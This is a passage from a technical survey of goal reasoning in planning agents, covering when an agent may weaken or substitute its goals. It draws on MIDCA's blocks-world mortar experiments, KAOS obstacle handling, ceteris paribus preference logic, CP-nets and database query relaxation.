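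Formally, the change from the centre to the bridge is a sibling replacement. But the centre has many siblings in the type hierarchy, several of them equally close to it, so the agent's reason to prefer the bridge comes from P and K′ rather than from the hierarchy. If the purpose had been to protect a hospital in the centre, the same news would not have been a reason to change the goal.

In another case, achieving the purpose requires a stronger goal. Cox describes a simulated underwater vehicle, controlled by MIDCA, that has to clear mines from two areas of a shipping lane so that ships can reach a harbour. Clearing the two areas makes the lane safe only if the rest of it has no mines. On the way to the first area, the vehicle detects a mine outside the lane. The agent infers that an enemy vessel may have laid the mine, but adopts only the goal of avoiding it because it doesn't endanger shipping.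 Later the vehicle finds a mine inside the lane, between the two areas. This mine makes K false, so the agent adds the goal of clearing it. Both mines were equally unexpected, so the agent needs to know the purpose to tell which one to clear.

Cox proposes that agents represent such reasoning explicitly as a graph of causes. The graph connects the current situation to a loss of future options, which justifies the new goal. He presents this as an open challenge to other researchers. One difficulty is distinguishing real problems from the minor surprises that agents constantly meet.

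### What a planner records about its own subgoals

A planner that creates its own subgoals has access to the reasons for them. Veloso and colleagues call these reasons the plan rationale and base their monitors on them. In one of their military examples, the top-level goal is to make a river impassable. This requires destroying every crossing that troops could use, so the planner adopts a subgoal for each known crossing and sets a monitor for others.

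Here P is the condition that the river is impassable, and K is the assumption that the list of crossings is complete. If the monitor detects a new crossing, K is false, and the planner adds a subgoal to destroy it, which restores the entailment. If a crossing becomes unusable for some other reason, that fact is added to K, so the agent can retract the subgoal of destroying it, and the planner can cut the corresponding steps, while still achieving P.

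Other monitors track the alternatives that the planner rejected. For example, a planner might reject Washington as a helicopter's landing site because of bad weather and choose Pittsburgh instead. It then monitors the weather in Washington and can return to that preferred option if the sky clears. Veloso and colleagues tested these monitors in an artificial domain with plans of up to 30 steps, where a change in the world made a shorter plan possible. The monitors saved more planning time when the change came earlier.

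If an agent has weakened stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D), such a monitor could alert it when more mortar arrives, provided the agent's planner had considered cementing the joint and rejected the option. The agent would still need a record of the original goal to have any reason to use the mortar.

Veloso and colleagues had not yet worked out how a planner should decide whether a monitored change justifies a new plan. Their rationale also starts at the top-level goal and works down. The planner can trace destroying a bridge to the goal of making the river impassable, but it has no record of why anyone wants that goal.

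### Refinement trees and KAOS

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, and they also record why it has to do it. They arrange goals in a tree, where a goal's parent is the reason for pursuing it and its subgoals are the means of achieving it. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, extends KAOS, a requirements method that gives these links a logical meaning. When a goal has a set of subgoals that are all required, the engineer must prove that the subgoals together entail it. This is the same as the definition of purpose, with the parent as P, one subgoal as g, and the other subgoals as part of K.

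The rest of K consists of facts about the environment. *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) includes these facts in the tree as domain assumptions. One assumption in its meeting scheduler model is that participants use the system's calendar. If this turns out to be false, the engineer can see which subgoals no longer achieve their parent.

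Van Lamsweerde and Letier address goals that are too ideal. For an ambulance service, a first draft might require every mobilized ambulance to reach its incident. Ambulances break down, so the engineer weakens the goal to cover only those that don't break down on the way. By itself, this change would leave some patients without help. KAOS therefore has the engineer also carry the new condition through the rest of the tree. This strengthens a companion goal, which now requires the service to mobilize, for every reported incident, an ambulance that doesn't break down on the way. Together the two goals still entail that an ambulance reaches every reported incident.

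In the notation of this section, the engineer has weakened g and strengthened K. A stronger K makes "K implies P" weaker, so more weakenings of g are safe. Someone must then make the stronger K true, but no ambulance service can promise that its vehicles won't break down. Van Lamsweerde and Letier expect engineers to refine and weaken the companion goal in turn. The process can also weaken goals higher up the tree, and the engineer must then check whether those goals still serve their parent goals.

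When nobody can remove an obstacle, the system can limit its effects. Van Lamsweerde and Letier distinguish two ways of doing this:

- Weak mitigation guarantees a weaker version of the obstructed goal. If a participant can't come to a meeting at the last minute, the goal that the participant attends becomes "attends or is excused".
- Strong mitigation guarantees the parent goal even though the subgoal fails. In a mine with a pump, the subgoal is to limit the flow of water, and the purpose further up is that no miner drowns. If too much water comes in, an alarm sounds and the miners leave.

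The mine example shows a safe weakening. "No miner is in a flooded mine" is weaker than "the mine is not flooded" because it allows an empty mine to flood, but it still entails that no miner drowns in the flood. The original goal doesn't mention miners, so an agent would not find the weaker one by moving "flooded" along a predicate hierarchy and would have to start from the purpose. The excused participant example is less certain to be safe. An apology may be enough if the purpose is to keep everyone informed, but not if the meeting needs that person's vote.

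KAOS also allows changes like the one on the battlefield, in which the engineer returns to the parent goal and chooses different subgoals. For example, if participants don't keep their electronic calendars up to date, the scheduler can ask them when they are free. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this goal substitution, using the term more loosely than in the strict definition.

A tree can support these judgements only if its links are correct. Winikoff begins with a rule that enough food, enough drink and the right medication keep a person healthy. In his example, the designer then checks the list and finds it incomplete, because health also requires exercise and company. A robot that relied on the shorter list could drop a daily walk from its goals and conclude that nothing important had changed.

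Checking the links can also be hard. Nguyen and colleagues say that KAOS is so expressive that reasoning about its models is undecidable. Their own more restricted language lets a program reason about models with thousands of elements, though only hundreds for some optimization problems. Engineers use these tools at the design stage, but an agent that has to change its goals while running would need to store the tree itself.

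### Why not plan for the purpose directly?

An agent has to know T, K and P to check whether a new goal serves P. If it knows all three, it could plan for P directly instead of for g. Every plan for g that leaves K true also achieves P, so the best plan for P is at least as good as the best of those plans, and the agent never has to decide how far to weaken g.

Paredes and Ruml, in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, make a similar objection to giving agents a separate component for changing goals. In earlier experiments in a strategy game, agents with such a component did better than agents that only replanned for their original goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that a better planner would do just as well, and built a small game, Harvester World, with the same main features. A harvester earns 50 points for each load of food it delivers to its base. It loses a point for every move and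 10 points whenever it shares a square with an enemy, and it can't see most of the grid.

Their planner maximizes the expected score and has no component for changing goals. Before each move, it generates several complete versions of the world that fit what it has seen. It finds the best plan in each version and takes the action with the best average result. In one test, the harvester was heading for food at position 7, discovered some at position 4, and took that back to base instead. In other tests, the planner brought a defender along before it had seen an enemy, and gave up on food that obstacles had made unreachable. The objective stayed the same throughout, although this behavior looks like goal change.

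The same approach works for the battlefield example. An agent whose goal is to hold the ground wherever the fighting is can keep that goal when the battle moves and only has to change its plan.

The experiments are small. Two of the three scenarios used a single map each, and Paredes and Ruml didn't run a goal-changing agent on the same maps for comparison. The tests support their limited conclusion that an agent doesn't necessarily need a separate goal reasoner to behave like this. The wider claim that an agent should always plan for the purpose itself faces several difficulties.

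Planning for the purpose can take too much computation. The agent in Harvester World had eight actions and looked at most 20 steps ahead. Paredes and Ruml accept that a single planner of this kind would not perform well in huge domains such as emergency response, and they suggest using planners at several levels. A high-level planner might decide to rescue survivors and treat the wounded, and a low-level planner would then take each of those actions as a goal. Goal change becomes useful again here, because a low-level planner that can't achieve its goal can either return the problem to the level above or relax the goal itself. The high-level planner could pass down "K implies P" with each goal to mark how far the low-level planner can relax it on its own.

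The agent may also lack a model of how its actions affect the purpose. Paredes and Ruml gave their planner the scoring rules and the enemy's pattern of movement, but an agent that builds towers may know that cementing A to D makes stable-on(A,D) true and know nothing about knocks. Whoever set the goal knew about knocks and chose a condition that the agent could plan for. This is a good reason to give the agent g instead of P, but it doesn't justify unsupervised weakening, because an agent without a model of knocks can't tell whether on(A,D) is good enough. The designer would have to supply the safe range, for example by adding "or tied with string" to the goal.

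Often nobody has written the purpose down. Cox observes that the justification for a planning problem usually stays in the researcher's head. To analyse the 1992 failures of London's ambulance dispatch system, van Lamsweerde and Letier had to reconstruct its goal tree from the official inquiry's report, where some of the goals were only implicit. Other purposes can't be stated formally. Winikoff argues that a designer can't formalize "keep the person safe" directly, and can only derive specific requirements from it, such as accompanying the person when they leave the house.

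An agent that doesn't know what its goal g is for can safely weaken it to h only if h and K together entail g. This condition is necessary because the purpose might be g itself, and sufficient because if h and K entail g, they entail everything that g and K do. Unless K happens to guarantee the cement, weakening stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) fails this test, and the agent has to ask what the joint is for or guess.

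## Does an agent that prefers the original goal also prefer the changed one?

People may know which outcomes they prefer even if they can't say what a cemented joint is for. An agent can be given such preferences instead of a purpose, but a preference for achieving the original goal may not extend to a changed one. An agent that prefers achieving its goal to not achieving it can weaken the goal, achieve the weaker version, and end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

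The basic account of how goals relate to preferences comes from Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. They treat preferences over outcomes as fundamental and goals as a convenient approximation to them. A goal only sorts outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that all succeed, and no guidance at all when none does. (An agent that adopts a goal usually also commits itself to pursuing it. Wellman and Doyle set that aside and ask only what makes a goal desirable.)

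### Better, all else being equal

Let ω ≽ ω′ mean that outcome ω is at least as good as outcome ω′. The simplest definition of a goal is far too demanding, because it makes γ a goal only if every outcome that satisfies γ is at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but some outcomes without bananas are better than getting them late or after slipping on a peel.

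The simple definition also fails when an agent has several goals. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, prove that it would leave only three levels of success: all goals achieved, some achieved, and none achieved. If each of the tower's three stable-on atoms were a goal in this sense, a tower with only the bottom joint cemented would be exactly as good as one with only the other two cemented. The first would be at least as good as the second because only the first satisfies stable-on(A,D), and the second would be at least as good as the first because only the second satisfies stable-on(C,A).

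Wellman and Doyle therefore compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect, which requires a list of respects. A framing describes each outcome by its values on a list of attributes, and no two outcomes may share a description. One of the attributes is whether γ holds. If w stands for the values of all the others, γ is a goal in that framing when

(γ, w) ≽ (¬γ, w)

for every w for which both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if at least one of these preferences is strict. If only one of the two outcomes exists for some w, there is nothing to compare, and that w has no effect on whether γ is a goal.

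### The raincoat

Whether a proposition is a goal can depend on the framing. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person would rather not be out in the rain, wants a raincoat when it can't be avoided, and otherwise prefers not to wear one. These numbers fit the description, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

| | In the rain | Not in the rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raincoat | 2 | 3 |
| No raincoat | 1 | 4 |

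In the framing ⟨raincoat, rain⟩, staying out of the rain is a goal. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing one is worse when the agent is out of the rain and going without one is worse when the agent is in it.

We can also replace the attribute "rain" with two others, "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain", and each outcome still has its own description. But when the person is out of the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both new attributes, so all else is no longer equal. This leaves only the comparison between the two outcomes in the rain, where wearing the raincoat is better, 2 to 1, so wearing a raincoat is a strict goal in this framing.

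The mirror-image framing, with "raincoat and rain" and "no raincoat and rain", makes going without a raincoat a strict goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that if neither a proposition nor its negation is a strict goal in some framing, then another framing makes the proposition a strict goal and yet another makes its negation one, unless the agent is indifferent to the proposition in every framing.

They look for stability in exact framings, in which every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. They prove that a goal in one framing remains a goal in any framing that only makes comparisons the first one already made. From this they conclude that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, which is too strong. In their example, the person also wants their dog to be free of fleas. Suppose the person minds rain more than fleas. In the exact framing ⟨no fleas, rain⟩, "no fleas"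 is a goal. Now replace "rain" with the attribute "the dog has no fleas exactly when the person is in the rain". The framing is still exact, but holding this attribute fixed while removing the fleas means moving the person into or out of the rain. One comparison is now between having no fleas but being in the rain and having fleas but staying out of the rain. The person prefers the second, so "no fleas" is no longer a goal. The new attribute is contrived, but the definition allows it.

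A designer therefore must choose attributes carefully. Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to repair the raincoat goal. The designer can build the qualification into the goal ("if I am in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), replace the goal with a more fundamental one ("I am dry"), or apply it only to outcomes in the rain.

### Why the old and new goals can't be compared directly

The obvious way to evaluate a goal change is to ask whether the agent prefers the old goal g or the new goal h. Doyle and colleagues extend the definition to any two conditions. Roughly, p is desired over q if, all else equal, outcomes with p but not q are at least as good as outcomes with q but not p.

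This comparison is useless for a weakened goal. If h is weaker than g, no outcome satisfies g and not h. For example, A cannot be cemented to D without being on D. One side of the comparison is therefore empty, and the definition holds trivially in both directions. So stable-on(A,D) and on(A,D) each count as desired over the other, however much the agent dislikes uncemented joints. A later version of the theory in Doyle and Wellman's *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994) has the same feature.

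The changed goal h is a goal in its own right if the agent prefers it to its negation. Strict substitution preserves this property, because in the logic of Doyle and colleagues, if two conditions are logically equivalent, one is a desire exactly when the other is. The other operations need more analysis, because most of them add or remove an "and" or an "or".

### Adding "and" and "or"

Suppose γ is a goal in a framing that has γ and γ′ as separate attributes. Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 4 states that:

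- "γ and γ′" is a goal in the framing ⟨γ and γ′, neither, γ′, the rest⟩;
- "γ or γ′" is a goal in the framing ⟨γ or γ′, not both, γ′, the rest⟩.

If the other attributes stay fixed, "γ and γ′" can change only when γ′ is true, so the first framing compares only having both with having γ′ alone. Likewise, "γ or γ′" can change only when γ′ is false, so the second framing compares only having γ alone with having neither. Since γ is a goal, the outcome with γ is at least as good in both comparisons.

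Neither comparison tests γ′, so the guarantee is weak. Adding a conjunct to a goal can produce something that still formally counts as a goal but that nobody should pursue. For example, if "A is cemented to D" is a goal, then in the first framing so is "A is cemented to D and the workshop is on fire", because an agent whose workshop is on fire would still rather have the joint cemented.

Doyle and colleagues have a stronger result for two desires that share no atoms and each consist of literals joined by "and". The conjunction and the disjunction of two such desires are both desires under a definition that compares every way of satisfying a desire with every way of failing to, all else being equal.

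The converses of Proposition 4 are false. An agent can want "γ and γ′" or want "γ or γ′" without wanting γ. So an agent that changes its goal by retracting a conjunct or settling on one disjunct may not want the new goal.

### Dropping a conjunct

Suppose a customer awards 10 points for a three-block stack with both joints cemented and none if only one is cemented, and each piece of mortar used subtracts 3 points.

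| | C cemented to A | C not cemented to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cemented to D | 4 | −3 |
| A not cemented to D | −3 | 0 |

The conjunction {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A)} is a goal because its value, 4, is higher than every other entry. But stable-on(A,D) by itself isn't a goal, because cementing A to D is better if C is cemented to A (4 against −3) and worse if it isn't (−3 against 0).

If an agent with one piece of mortar retracts stable-on(C,A) and achieves the weakened goal {stable-on(A,D)}, it ends up with −3. If it retracts both conjuncts and does nothing, it ends up with 0. A stack with both joints cemented, which is worth 4, also satisfies the weakened goal, but the agent can't reach that outcome.

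Knowing about the shortage changes which conditions the agent wants, because Doyle and colleagues allow an agent to exclude outcomes it knows to be impossible. With three pieces of mortar, neither cementing A to D nor leaving them uncemented is a desire. With one piece, the outcome worth 4 is impossible, and the only comparison left for this joint is −3 against 0. Leaving the joint uncemented is then a strict desire, so an agent that retracts one conjunct is pursuing something it would rather avoid. With no mortar, no comparison remains, and stable-on(A,D) and its negation both count as desires.

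### Specializing a disjunction

Now suppose the goal is for the joint between A and D to be cemented or tied with string. Either method works well by itself, but damp mortar rots the string, and the rotten string weakens the mortar.

| | Tied | Not tied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cemented | 1 | 5 |
| Not cemented | 4 | 0 |

Every way of satisfying "cemented or tied" has a value above 0, so the disjunction is a goal, but "cemented" alone is not, because adding mortar to a tied joint lowers its value from 4 to 1. An agent with a tied joint has already achieved the disjunction. If it specializes the goal to "cemented" and adds mortar without first removing the string, it achieves the new goal but loses 3 points.

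The result can be worse if the disjunction is a goal only in the framing from Proposition 4, which compares cement alone with neither. Suppose the agent's goal is "cemented or nailed", and nailing splits the block, for a value of −2. The disjunction still qualifies as a goal in that framing, whatever nailing does. An agent that has no mortar and specializes the goal to "nailed" would be better off leaving the blocks alone.

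### From a cemented joint to a dry one

Generalizing a predicate replaces it with a disjunction. For example, A is on D when the joint is either cemented or dry. Proposition 4 therefore guarantees that an agent that wants stable-on(A,D) also wants on(A,D), but only under one framing, which is wrong for an agent without mortar.

Suppose a cemented joint is worth 2 points, no joint is worth 0, and a dry joint is worth −1 because a loose block might fall on someone. A framing has to give the cemented and dry joints different descriptions, so "on" needs a second attribute beside it. Two choices are available:

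- With ⟨on, dry⟩, "on" can change only when "dry" is false. The comparison is between a cemented joint and no joint, or 2 against 0, so on(A,D) is a goal.
- With ⟨on, cemented⟩, "on" can change only when "cemented" is false. The comparison is between a dry joint and no joint, or −1 against 0, so on(A,D) is not a goal.

Proposition 4 gives the first comparison. (Its extra attribute, "not both", is always true here because no joint is both cemented and dry.) But an agent generalizes its goal because it can't cement the joint, so it needs the second comparison, which its preference for cement doesn't settle.

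The same gap affects other ways of weakening a goal. Someone who wants truck1 at the depot may or may not prefer having truck2 there to an empty depot. Someone who wants a battery charged to at least 80 percent may have no use for 70 percent if the journey takes 75.

Conversely, an agent that wants on(A,D) may not want the more specific goal stable-on(A,D). If a dry joint is worth 1 but the price of mortar lowers the value of a cemented joint to −1, specializing the goal makes it harmful.

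### Assuming that preferences are independent

Wellman and Doyle suggest that designers justify such operations with further assumptions, mainly preferential independence. An attribute is preferentially independent of the others if the agent ranks its values the same way whatever values the others take.

With this assumption, both converses hold. If having both γ and γ′ is at least as good as having γ′ alone, then γ is an improvement when γ′ is true. By independence, it is also an improvement when γ′ is false, so γ is a goal. The argument for "or" goes in the opposite direction. If having γ alone is at least as good as having neither, then by independence having both is at least as good as having γ′ alone. An agent with independent preferences can therefore safely retract a conjunct. The assumption fails for the customer who pays only for finished stacks and for the mortar and string that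 spoil each other.

Independence doesn't solve the problem for generalization, because a cemented joint is always on, so "on" and "cemented" can't vary freely. The designer could treat the joint as a single attribute with the values cemented, dry and absent. Independence would then guarantee that the agent ranks these values the same way in every context, but the designer would still have to specify that dry ranks above absent. Wellman and Doyle mention this kind of extension to attributes with more than two values, ordered by increasing preference.

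Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving even a genuine goal may not raise expected utility, because an action that achieves it usually changes other attributes too. For example, an agent that cements A to D may use up mortar that it needed more elsewhere.

Planners can still break goals into parts. Doyle and Wellman say explicitly that they don't want to discourage useful operations merely because they can be unsound. But a program that uses such operations either risks acting against its preferences or makes an unstated assumption about them. When an agent retracts a conjunct, that assumption is usually independence.

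### Later work on all-else-equal preferences

Doyle and Wellman's 1994 theory replaces framings with the more general notion of contextual equivalence, which specifies which outcomes count as otherwise the same for each set of propositions being compared. A designer no longer has to describe every outcome by a list of attributes, but still has to decide what "otherwise the same" means. Under extra conditions on the equivalence, conjunctions and disjunctions of suitably independent goals are also goals.

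Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, build on this approach by making the list of things held equal part of the logical language. A formula can then refer to outcomes that are at least as good as the current one and agree with it on every item in the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*, they gave a complete set of axioms for finite lists, but finding one for arbitrary infinite lists is still an open problem.

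They also distinguish "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". The encyclopedia's example is a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. The difference matters for goal change because goals tend to change when something has gone wrong. A user who says that dry joints are fine may have been assuming normal conditions, and those may no longer hold for an agent that has just lost its mortar to somebody else.

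Another approach lets preferences depend on context explicitly. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduced conditional preference networks in *CP-nets* (2004). A CP-net is a graph with one node for each attribute and an arrow from one attribute to another if preferences about the second depend on the first. Each node has a table that ranks its attribute's values for every combination of values of the attributes pointing to it. The raincoat example needs one arrow, from rain to raincoat, and three statements:

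1. No rain is better than rain.
2. In the rain, a raincoat is better than no raincoat.
3. Out of the rain, no raincoat is better than a raincoat.

Each statement holds all else being equal, and together they rank all four outcomes. Being out of the rain without a raincoat beats being out of the rain with one (statement 3), which beats being in the rain with one (statement 1), which beats being in the rain without one (statement 2). The network doesn't have to classify the raincoat as a goal or a non-goal.

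For the joint between A and D, a table could rank cemented above dry and dry above absent. An agent needs this ranking before it generalizes. The customer who pays only for finished stacks is harder to represent, because the preference about each joint depends on the other joint. The graph therefore has arrows in both directions, but the usual methods assume it has no cycles. The designer could remove the cycle by merging the two joints into one attribute with four values.

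Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, use an extended form of CP-nets for concretion. BDI (belief, desire and intention) is a common design for agent programs. The example agent has the goal of ordering a meal, with no particular meal specified. With two soups, two main courses and two wines, it has eight ways to make the goal specific, and a standard BDI agent takes the first that applies. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues add conditional preferences to the agent's program, such as fish over meat at a French restaurant, and the agent uses them to fill in the goal. The goal doesn't contain these preferences, so the designer has to supply them separately.

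### What the mortar experiment measured

Cox's group tested goal change in an experiment reported in 2016 and 2017. The group ran MIDCA 260 times in the blocks world with mortar, varying the number of goals and the supply of mortar. In one condition the agent could generalize its goals from stable-on to on, and in the other its goals were fixed. The score was a percentage of the points available if every tower were fully mortared.

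The two versions did equally well when mortar was plentiful, but when it was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher and the fixed-goal agent's score fell to zero. With the mortar supply held at five pieces, the fixed-goal agent's performance also deteriorated more as the number of goals grew. The group had set out to reproduce the trend that Cox and Veloso found in 1998 in a different domain, air campaign planning.

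The four-block tower with one piece of mortar shows where the difference comes from. The changed goal, with one cemented joint and two dry ones, scores 5 of the 7 available points, and the fixed goal scores none.

The scoring rule, one point per block and one per cemented joint, largely determines this result. If each joint is counted with the block above it, a tower scores one point for the bottom block, two for each cemented joint and one for each dry joint. A cemented joint therefore always scores more than a dry one, and a dry one more than an absent one, whatever the other joints are like. Using this rule thus assumes both preferential independence and the ranking that generalization needs. The rule also limits how badly the goal-changing agent can do. A dry tower of n blocks scores n of the 2n − 1 available points, so an agent that can build all its towers dry always scores more than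 half.

A different scoring rule can reverse the result even if the agent behaves the same way. Suppose each dry joint loses two points because the tower might collapse, and the other scores stay the same. The changed goal earns 1 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 the other agent gets for doing nothing. The two agents tie when the penalty is 1.5 points per dry joint. The experiment shows that MIDCA can detect a planning failure, change the goal and recover points that a fixed goal would lose, in a domain where the weaker goal keeps most of the value. Because the designers built that value into the score, the experiment can't show that weakening a goal preserves value in general.

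The fixed goal's score of zero also depends on the planner. An agent that cemented blocks until the mortar ran out would end with A cemented to D. If unfinished towers count, that agent would score 3 points, and the advantage of changing the goal would shrink from 5 points to 2.

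## Which weaker goal should an agent choose?

MIDCA had one piece of mortar, so it cemented the top joint of the tower and left the other two dry. It could just as well have cemented either of those instead. Cox's group recommends changing a goal minimally, but its definitions don't specify which changes count as minimal.

A natural reading is that the agent should choose the strongest weakening it can achieve. Let L be the set of goals the agent is willing to consider. A goal h in L is a minimal weakening of g, from the current state, if:

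- h is at least as weak as g;
- some plan achieves h;
- no goal in L that meets these two conditions is stronger than h.

If the agent can achieve g itself, only g and goals equivalent to it qualify. If L is finite and contains the empty goal, at least one minimal weakening exists, because the agent can achieve the empty goal by doing nothing.

The definition is useless unless L is restricted. Suppose L contains every condition on states, including disjunctions. With one piece of mortar, the agent can reach 229 states. For each of them, "the cemented tower or exactly this state" is a minimal weakening, because the only stronger weakening is g itself, which the agent cannot achieve. One of these goals is "the cemented tower or the blocks exactly as they are now", so the agent could choose a goal that fits the definition and achieve it without moving.

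For the tower, a sensible L is the set of 27 goals from earlier, in which each joint must be cemented, must exist but may be dry, or isn't mentioned.

| Joints that must be cemented | Number of goals | Mortar needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | none |
| 1 | 12 | 1 piece |
| 2 | 6 | 2 pieces |
| 3 | 1 | 3 pieces |

With one piece of mortar, the agent can achieve the 20 goals in the first two rows, and the minimal weakenings are the three complete towers with one cemented joint. With no mortar, the only minimal weakening would be the dry tower. For a tower with ten joints and five pieces of mortar, there are 252 minimal weakenings.

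### One closest goal for each outcome

Database researchers face a similar problem when a query misses an answer that the user expected. *Query Repairs* (ten Cate, Kolaitis and Lutz, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants films released in both France and Germany, but writes a query that also requires both releases to be in the same year. The query misses *Nosferatu*, which in the example was released in France in 2024 and in Germany in 2025. Allowing the years to differ repairs the query. Dropping the condition about Germany would also return the film, but it changes the query far more than necessary.

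For each original query q, Ten Cate and colleagues define an ordering that ranks other queries by how close they are to q. A repair is a query that gives the right results on the user's examples when no query closer to q does. They compare two orderings, one based on which answers change and the other on the number of atoms added and deleted.

The two orderings can disagree. Suppose a query returns every point from which a traveller can follow four arrows back to the start, and the user also wants it to return a point on a loop of three arrows. If the new query has to keep all the old answers, the closest one by the first ordering requires a round trip of twelve arrows, because the traveller can go around the three-arrow loop four times or the four-arrow loop three times. By the second ordering there are four closest queries, each dropping one of the original four conditions.

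Under the first ordering, the closest generalization is always unique if one exists. The tower has three minimal weakenings because nobody has told the agent which outcome to accept, so choosing among these goals means choosing among three outcomes. If the user accepts one particular state, the strongest of the 27 goals that the state satisfies is also unique. At each joint, this goal has the strictest setting that the state satisfies. For a tower with only the top joint cemented, it is MIDCA's goal.

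The agent could also postpone the choice by adopting the disjunction of the three goals, "the full tower, with at least one joint cemented". Seven states satisfy it, compared with four for each of the three goals, and the planner can cement whichever joint is most convenient. If L allows only conjunctions, the strongest goal that covers all three is the dry tower, which would let the planner leave the mortar unused.

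A user can also change the data, rather than the query, until the query succeeds. Similarly, an agent can keep its goal and look for more mortar. This isn't necessarily easier. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (Comer and Tannen, 2026) shows that for database queries that can both combine tables and leave out columns, finding the smallest change to the data that works is NP-hard, and so is approximating it well.

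### Relaxing a goal one step at a time

An agent still needs a way to find the minimal weakenings. Chu's (1999) United States patent, *Database system with query relaxation using type abstraction hierarchy*, describes a system that relaxes a query's conditions by moving them up a hierarchy step by step until the database returns at least one answer.

For the tower, each step either generalizes stable-on to on or drops an on atom. The agent first tests g and finds no plan. The three goals one step away also fail because each still needs two pieces of mortar. Of the six goals two steps away, three drop one joint and keep the other two cemented, so they fail as well. The other three are the minimal weakenings. The agent finds them all after ten tests. Chu's rule would let it stop at the first success, and the order of testing would then determine which joint gets the mortar.

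If every step makes the goal strictly weaker, the first achievable goal that this search finds is a minimal weakening. Any stronger goal in L would be fewer steps away, so the agent would already have tested it. But other minimal weakenings may be more steps away, and an agent that stops at the first achievable goal won't find them.

*Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, describes three kinds of step: replacing a predicate with a more general one, replacing a constant with a more general one, and breaking a link between two conditions, as in the film example. In one of the paper's examples, a query about Terry mailing an invitation to 34 Cherry Lane fails. The system relaxes it to "Terry communicates the invitation to someone who lives at 34 Cherry Lane", which also covers telling that person face to face. As a change of goal, this isn't quite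 a weakening, because if nobody lives at the house, Terry can mail the invitation there and satisfy the old goal but not the new one.

Their system also lets users state constraints that apply to every query. A traveller who hates Kennedy airport can rule it out once, and the system then omits any route from Washington to Paris that passes through it. Constraints could also narrow an agent's choice of weaker goal. For example, "never leave the bottom joint dry" eliminates two of the tower's three minimal weakenings. A designer who knows which goals serve the original purpose could supply that range as a constraint.

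### Conflicts and corrections

An agent can also work out which parts of g conflict, rather than searching outward from g. Godfrey (1994), in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries*, studies two kinds of subquery. A minimal failing subquery fails, but removing any one of its conditions makes it succeed. A maximal succeeding subquery succeeds, but adding back any one of the original query's other conditions makes it fail. A simple method finds one subquery of either kind with N further queries, where N is the length of the original query.

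To find a minimal failing part of the tower goal, the agent tries leaving out each atom in turn:

1. Leave out stable-on(A,D). The other two atoms still need two pieces of mortar, so the goal still fails, and the agent discards stable-on(A,D).
2. Leave out stable-on(C,A) as well. The agent can achieve what remains, so it puts this atom back.
3. Leave out stable-on(B,C) instead. Again the agent can achieve the rest, so it puts this atom back too.

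The result is {stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}. This set explains the failure but doesn't show how to repair it. An agent that weakens only stable-on(C,A) still has a conflict between the top and bottom joints.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the corresponding notions for planning, building on 2020 work by Rebecca Eifler and colleagues. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan achieves together, although dropping any one of them makes the others in the set achievable together. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable together, when removing only some of the set would not be enough. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The only minimal unsolvable subset is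 {dinner, match}, and the minimal correction sets are {dinner} and {match}.

The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one goal from every unsolvable subset. In the tower goal, each pair of stable-on atoms is a minimal unsolvable subset. An agent has to give up two of the three atoms to remove at least one from each pair, so the minimal correction sets are the same three pairs.

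As with any retraction, the agent should first write out the on atoms that the goal entails, so that dropping the requirement for cement doesn't also drop the requirement for a tower. The on atoms don't conflict with anything, so the correction sets stay the same. Removing a correction set now leaves three on atoms and one stable-on atom, which is a minimal weakening. Writing out the entailed atoms first thus lets a method that only deletes atoms also generalize them.

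These methods carry over from databases to goals because a plan that achieves a goal also achieves any weaker version of it, so any part of an achievable goal is achievable. But each test requires solving a planning problem instead of running a database query, and a planner may run out of time before establishing whether a plan exists.

Listing all the options is much harder than finding one. Godfrey shows that the time needed to find any fixed number of minimal failing or maximal succeeding subqueries grows polynomially with the query's length N, but that finding about N of them is NP-hard. The number of such subqueries can also be exponential in N. The ten-joint tower with five pieces of mortar has 210 minimal unsolvable subsets, one for each choice of six joints, and 252 minimal correction sets.

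Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people can make good choices with this kind of information. They gave 131 participants 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The participants knew how many points each goal was worth, but the software did not have these values, so it could explain which goals conflicted but not which to give up. Half of the participants asked questions through a language model (GPT-4.1-mini), and the others used fixed templates. Their average scores were 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, which was not a statistically significant difference, and only 19 people found the best combination. The participants using the language model rated the explanations as more helpful. The test used only one planning problem, but it suggests that people struggle to choose well among hundreds of corrections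 even when they know what each goal is worth.

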